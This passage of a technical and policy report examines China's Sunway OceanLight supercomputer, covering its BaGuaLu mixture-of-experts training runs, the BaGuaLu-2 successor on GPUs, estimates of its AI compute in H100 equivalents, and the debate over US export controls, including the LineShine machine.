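Each node has 96 GB of memory, so the model fits and leaves about 67 GB for activations, the intermediate results that a training step has to keep. By the same calculation, the 14.5-trillion-parameter model needed only about 2.4 GB per node.

The 29 GB may also help explain the low speed. A chip needs almost a tenth of a second to read that much from memory once, and updating a parameter takes very little arithmetic. If each expert received few tokens per step, the chips would have spent much of their time moving parameters.

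### Why the parameter count says little

The figure of 174 trillion parameters attracted attention because it is close to some estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain. South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain scale AI model* reported in June 2022 that scientists had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". The comparison is only about size. A model's parameters are random numbers before training, so an untrained model can't do anything useful, even with 174 trillion of them.

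The parameter count is especially uninformative for a mixture-of-experts model, because adding experts makes the model bigger but barely changes the computation per token. The router still sends each token to only a few experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training a model with a very large parameter count also doesn't require a large computer. In 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) in ten days.

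In Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who worked on BaGuaLu, said that adding experts to increase a model's parameter count did not guarantee better performance. A model's capability depends much less on its total parameter count than on how many parameters it uses per token, how much good data it learns from and how long it is trained.

### A finished language model?

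The best candidate for a complete language model trained on Sunway is Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021. Tang led the project. The model was a mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion parameters and handled Chinese, English and images. In an interview transcript, *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang confirmed that the team had used the Sunway supercomputer, but said it had used "a normal architecture" for smaller models of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. He also said that Chinese companies had copied the big model onto hard disks to run it themselves, because hosting it for them would have cost too much.

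Wu Dao 2.0 was probably more than a speed test, since companies would hardly have copied a model that didn't work. Its quality is much harder to judge. Tang said the team had not compared it with GPT-3 because they couldn't get access to OpenAI's model. There seems to be no detailed public account of how long the team trained the full model on Sunway, or of how it performed on standard language tests.

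Tang said that in June 2021 the team had trained a still larger model, with 100 trillion parameters, but not "until convergence", the point at which further training brings little improvement. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said.

Raw speed can't have been the main obstacle to finishing a good model. OpenAI put the training of GPT-3 at about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which would take less than four days at 1 EFLOPS. A dense model like GPT-3, which uses all its parameters for every token, might have run slower on OceanLight, but even at a tenth of that speed, training would have taken only five weeks. Software was probably a bigger problem. Most AI researchers write code for Nvidia's GPUs, and Tang said that some of Wu Dao's code would not run on a normal computer. A team that moved to Sunway had to rewrite much of the software it could otherwise have reused. It also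 had to share the machine with physicists, chemists and climate scientists.

### Later work, and a move to GPUs

Some researchers kept working on the software. *SWattention* (2024) adapts attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others, to the SW26010-Pro. The standard method writes a large table of comparisons to main memory, which this chip does badly. SWattention splits the table into blocks that fit in the scratchpads and fetches the next block while the cores work on the current one. It made attention about 2.5 times as fast in mixed precision, but made training whole GPT-style models at most 1.26 times as fast, since attention is only part of the work. SwFormer, a 2025 project, continued the effort to run transformers, the type of network behind most language models, efficiently on Sunway.

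Scientists have also used OceanLight for physical simulations that include neural networks. *TensorMD* uses machine learning to calculate the forces between atoms, and the 2025 flame simulation uses deep learning to model combustion at high pressure. These programs suit a scientific supercomputer better than language models do, because they are still mostly simulation.

*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to BaGuaLu, used GPUs instead of Sunway processors. All its tests ran on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. Each GPU has 64 GB of memory and a peak of 480 TFLOPS in BF16, nearly nine times that of an SW26010-Pro. Those figures match neither Nvidia's A100 nor its H100, so the vendor may well be Chinese. Jidong Zhai of Tsinghua worked on both versions of BaGuaLu.

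The new software deals with uneven loads among experts, which better routers have reduced but not eliminated. The loads were close to even in about 97 percent of training steps, but in the rest the busiest expert could get up to 2.6 times the average. A GPU with too many tokens may run out of memory and crash the whole job. In one test on 512 GPUs, a restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Leaving enough memory free for the worst case avoids the crashes but slows down all the other steps.

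BaGuaLu-2 adjusts its memory use during training. It predicts how much memory each small batch of data will need. If a batch needs too much, it discards some activations and recalculates them later, moves them to CPU memory, or stores them in a shorter number format. It schedules this extra work for when the GPU would otherwise be waiting. On average, BaGuaLu-2 was about 13 percent faster than the better of two existing systems.

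The largest model in the tests had 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it used 35 billion per token. On all 12,288 GPUs, Zhai and colleagues sustained 2.01 EFLOPS, which they put at 35 percent of peak. The GPUs' combined peak, 5.9 EFLOPS, is only slightly higher than that of the 96,000 Sunway chips in the 2022 tests, but the team sustained about twice the speed with roughly an eighth as many chips. The improvement is partly due to four more years of work on training software, and the models differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hardware. The model was also far smaller than the one that made headlines in 2022, and much closer in design to the language models that Chinese companies release.

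## Sunway in the debate over limiting and measuring China's AI computing power

People cite OceanLight in arguments about how much AI computing power China has and whether US export controls can limit it. Both arguments depend partly on the machine's size, and published figures for its size differ.

### How big OceanLight is

The BaGuaLu team used 96,000 chips, and Liu and colleagues used 107,520 for their quantum simulation. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* describes a machine with 102,400 chips and a simulation that used 98,304 of them.

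| Chips | Groups of 256 | What the figure counts | 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 | 375 | Chips in the largest AI tests | 5.31 EFLOPS |
| 98,304 | 384 | Chips in the flame simulation | 5.44 EFLOPS |
| 102,400 | 400 | Chips installed, according to the flame paper | 5.66 EFLOPS |
| 107,520 | 420 | Chips in the 2021 quantum simulation | 5.95 EFLOPS |

Most of these figures are the sizes of particular jobs, which don't have to fill the machine. Only 102,400 and 107,520 conflict, since a program can't run on more chips than the machine has. The operators may have removed or reassigned twenty groups of nodes after 2021, or 102,400 may be the number of chips open to ordinary users, but the difference is only 5 percent either way.

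The two figures for the chip's FP64 speed, 13.8 TFLOPS and the 14.03 in The Next Platform, are even closer. The managing cores would explain the difference if they each completed 16 operations per clock cycle at about 2.1 GHz, adding 0.2 TFLOPS in total. Liu and colleagues give 4.7 TFLOPS for a pair of core groups, or about 14.1 for the whole chip, which is closer to the higher figure.

The machine's reported Linpack scores may differ because the tests used different numbers of chips. The anonymous report of 1.05 EFLOPS gave a peak of 1.3 EFLOPS, which matches about 94,000 chips. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) gives a score of 1.22 EFLOPS for the full machine (the article prints "petaflops", evidently by mistake). Each score is a little over 80 percent of its peak.

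OceanLight's location is less certain. The Next Platform put it in Wuxi in 2022, but four years later Morgan put it in Qingdao in the same publication. Several of the quantum simulation's authors worked at the Wuxi center, which may be why people assumed the machine was there. Qingdao seems somewhat more likely because that claim is more recent, but neither article gives evidence. Someone compiling a list of Chinese supercomputers could therefore count OceanLight twice.

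### OceanLight in GPUs

Analysts often express a machine's AI computing power as a number of Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak 16-bit speed of 312 TFLOPS, and its H100, from 2022, about 990. By peak 16-bit speed, the 96,000 Sunway chips in the BaGuaLu tests equal about 17,000 A100s or 5,400 H100s, or about 18 Sunway chips per H100.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates OceanLight at 6,008 H100s because it starts from the larger chip count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses a different definition in its public database. It divides a machine's fastest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. The SW26010-Pro has no faster 8-bit mode, so OceanLight would count as only about 3,000 H100s by this definition.

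All these conversions use peak speeds. A better comparison for AI training uses the speeds that the BaGuaLu team sustained. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs on GPUs average 40 percent of peak, which gives the following numbers:

| Basis of comparison | A100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 17,000 | 5,400 |
| Training speed, 1.93 trillion parameters | 9,500 | 3,000 |
| Training speed, 14.5 trillion parameters | 8,000 | 2,500 |
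| Training speed, 174 trillion parameters | 1,800 | 600 |

The training figures are rough because GPUs often do worse than 40 percent on mixture-of-experts models. At the 35 percent that the BaGuaLu-2 team reached, each figure would be a seventh higher. OceanLight was still worth roughly half its nominal value on the two smaller models and about a tenth on the largest.

The flame simulation shows some of the reasons programs run below the chip's peak speed. Its neural networks use GeLU, a mathematical function also common in language models. The Sunway chip has no special hardware for such functions, and GeLU initially took 48 percent of the networks' running time. Switching to 16-bit numbers made the matrix arithmetic more than four times as fast, but cut the networks' total time by only 29 percent. The team then replaced the GeLU formula with a table of precomputed values, and after further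 tuning, the networks reached 40 percent of the chip's peak speed. The whole program reached 21.8 percent on the full-scale run, partly because its fluid calculations do little arithmetic on each number they read.

A Sunway chip can therefore run neural networks fairly efficiently if programmers put in enough work. Memory speed is also less of a handicap for AI than for scientific computing. To run at full speed, the SW26010-Pro has to do 180 operations at 16-bit precision for every byte it fetches, compared with about 150 for an A100 and 300 for an H100. OceanLight's 96,000 chips have 9.2 petabytes of memory, while 17,000 A100s have at most 1.4, which is too little to train the 174-trillion-parameter model without moving data to other storage.

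The network is probably a bigger problem. Splitting a model over 96,000 slow chips takes much more communication than splitting it over 5,400 fast ones, and OceanLight's links between groups of nodes have low bandwidth.

### Counting China's AI computing power

A TOP500 rank is a poor measure of AI computing power, because it is based on FP64 performance on Linpack and AI chips are much faster in shorter number formats. Pilz and colleagues compare Japan's Fugaku with Eagle, a Microsoft machine that uses H100s. Eagle is only about a quarter faster on Linpack, but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The list also omits most of the largest AI machines, since companies gain little from tying up valuable computers to run Linpack. In March 2025 the largest known AI machine was Colossus, owned by the American company xAI. Its 200,000 Nvidia GPUs had about 33 times OceanLight's peak 16-bit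 performance.

Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from announcements, news reports and existing lists. They were unsure whether to include OceanLight because its processors are mainly CPUs, but did so because the chips have a 16-bit mode and the machine was among the ten most powerful of its time. Their table lists it as the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2021, solely because of its theoretical peak performance.

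The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a single machine can distort it. OceanLight's peak equals almost a third of the Chinese capacity Pilz and colleagues had found by the end of 2021, but only about 4 percent of the national total that the market research company IDC estimated for that year. China's share of the dataset rose to about 40 percent in early 2022 and fell to around 15 percent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the rise was real, and OceanLight may explain part of it.

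This method can find an undeclared machine only if someone publishes something about it. OceanLight's users wrote papers, but the method would probably miss a Sunway machine reserved for secret work. Outsiders also can't easily check the Chinese entries, because Epoch AI hides their names and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It does so to keep owners from deleting the information it relies on. Pilz and colleagues mention Chinese web pages that went blank or began to carry malware after public reports cited them.

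Epoch AI also counts chips by manufacturer and owner, but its ownership data covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips, so it excludes Sunway. The omission is small. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a Chinese total of 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, and OceanLight's peak is less than 1 percent of that. Ten undeclared copies of OceanLight would have added only about 7 percent.

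Individual Chinese clusters have also overtaken OceanLight. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had acquired about 310,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation by the end of 2024. Many were probably H20s, a version for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the H100's computing power. Even if all of them were H20s, ByteDance had more than seven times OceanLight's peak computing power, though not necessarily in one place.

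Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Seven percent of Colossus as it was in March 2025 would already be 14,000 H100s. In October 2026, the computer maker Sugon showed a system for more than 100,000 Chinese AI processor cards, according to Wang and Ma's (2026) article in the state-run Global Times, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*. The article doesn't give the cards' speed. If they matched the 480-TFLOPS GPUs in the BaGuaLu-2 tests, 100,000 of them would have about eight times OceanLight's peak speed.

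### The argument over export controls

The Next Platform argued against the controls in 2022, calling OceanLight proof that an exascale machine doesn't need the most advanced chip manufacturing. It said that Chinese-made parts mattered more to China than saving electricity. Morgan made a similar argument in 2026. China had an exascale computer more than a year before the United States, and Morgan thinks China "can easily afford" such machines, although they are expensive.

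This is a good argument about weapons, which were the stated reason for the 2021 listings. A government that wants to simulate nuclear explosions needs one or a few very fast computers and will pay a lot for them. If it can build one from 14-nanometer chips, a control that doubles the price won't stop it.

AI takes far more chips because companies need them for experiments, for training and for serving millions of users, so a higher cost per chip means less computing power overall. Pilz and colleagues argue that limited access to chips makes large AI machines more expensive in China and reduces how many it can build. Sunway fits that argument, since a developer needs 18 of its chips to match the rated performance of one H100, and probably more in practice.

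But nobody outside the program can say how much more expensive Sunway is. Pilz and colleagues leave OceanLight's cost and power use blank. Chinese chips also aren't always poor value for money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, at a third of the H100's speed and price. The 910B's main disadvantages were slower data transfer and limited supply.

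The case for the controls is strongest on supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's annual output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and that the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Sunway avoids that bottleneck by using ordinary memory, but this makes each chip slower.

Defenders of the controls can also point out that Chinese AI developers have mostly chosen GPUs and other accelerators over Sunway. But those developers could often buy Nvidia chips, legally or illegally. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Even if each chip were only as fast as an A100, their combined peak performance would have been more than five times OceanLight's. The developers' choice shows that Sunway was less convenient than Nvidia, but not that it was unusable. A complete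 ban might make Sunway more attractive, though the BaGuaLu-2 tests suggest that developers would turn to other Chinese accelerators first.

Critics also argue that today's shortages give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and a reason to improve. This is plausible, and OceanLight doesn't disprove it. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but this depends partly on how fast Chinese manufacturers learn to make HBM.

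### What OceanLight's timing rules out

OceanLight can't show whether the 2021 listing worked, because it was reportedly already running in March 2021, before the listing took effect on April 8. By then the design center had finished designing the processor, and a factory had made about 100,000 chips. The engineers designed it when they could still get American design software without the license that the listing later required.

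The machine shows that the 2015 restrictions on other Chinese centers did not keep China from reaching exascale. But neither critics nor supporters of the 2021 listing can use the machine's speed or its old manufacturing process as evidence of whether that listing worked. At most, fear of future controls may have encouraged the program to use a Chinese factory.

A Sunway processor designed after April 2021 would be a much better test. The flame simulation, presented in November 2025, still used the SW26010-Pro. This suggests that the design center has no successor, but the evidence is weak because the program has become secretive and scientists often use older machines. Even if there were no successor, the cause could be a lack of money or a change of plan.

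### LineShine

The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which the United States put on the Entity List on the same day as the design center, has since provided a better test. In June 2026 its new machine, LineShine, took first place on the TOP500 with 2.198 EFLOPS, ahead of the American El Capitan's 1.809 (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). LineShine was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China. Work on its hardware began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), so the whole project came after the listing and the broader controls of October 2022.

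LineShine has about 45,000 LX2 processors, each with 304 cores that use the Arm instruction set. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen center designed the LX2 with Huawei, but Dongarra notes that the chip's manufacturer and manufacturing process are undisclosed.

*China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (Popa, 2026) calls LineShine "a direct answer" to the export controls. LineShine is better evidence for critics of the controls than OceanLight is. It delivers 52 GFLOPS per watt on Linpack, not far below El Capitan's 61. That would be very hard to reach with a 14-nanometer process, so the Shenzhen center has probably obtained tens of thousands of modern chips despite being on the US Entity List.

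It is less clear whether China made the chips by itself. *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (Ling, 2026) reports that the center's deputy director, Huang Xiaohui, claimed full independence in everything from the hardware to the core software. But if a foreign factory made the LX2 for an intermediary, LineShine would be an example of evasion, which calls for better enforcement. The same would be true if its 1.5 petabytes of HBM were obtained that way, and Dongarra names no supplier for the memory.

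The machine is less impressive for AI. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that mostly uses lower-precision number formats, with 7.92 EFLOPS to El Capitan's 16.7. Its 16-bit peak of about 11 EFLOPS equals that of roughly 11,000 H100s. It drew 42 megawatts during the Linpack run, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that a Meta cluster with more than twice that many H100s needs about 40 megawatts.

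In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said China wanted to convince the world that export controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details." Reuters suggested that LineShine had no advanced AI chips because China couldn't get the tools to make them. That may be right, but LineShine's designers describe building matrix units into the CPU as a deliberate choice, and Fugaku also has no GPUs.

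LineShine is not evidence about Sunway chips, because it has a different processor, instruction set, network and builder. Neither the design center nor NRCPC appears in the published accounts of its development. The flame simulation allows a rough comparison of the processors, because the team also ran it on a 256-node pilot system with LX2 chips. On a smaller test problem, the program reached similar shares of each chip's peak performance, 28.5 percent on Sunway and 29.4 percent on the LX2, but the LX2's peak is more than four times as high.
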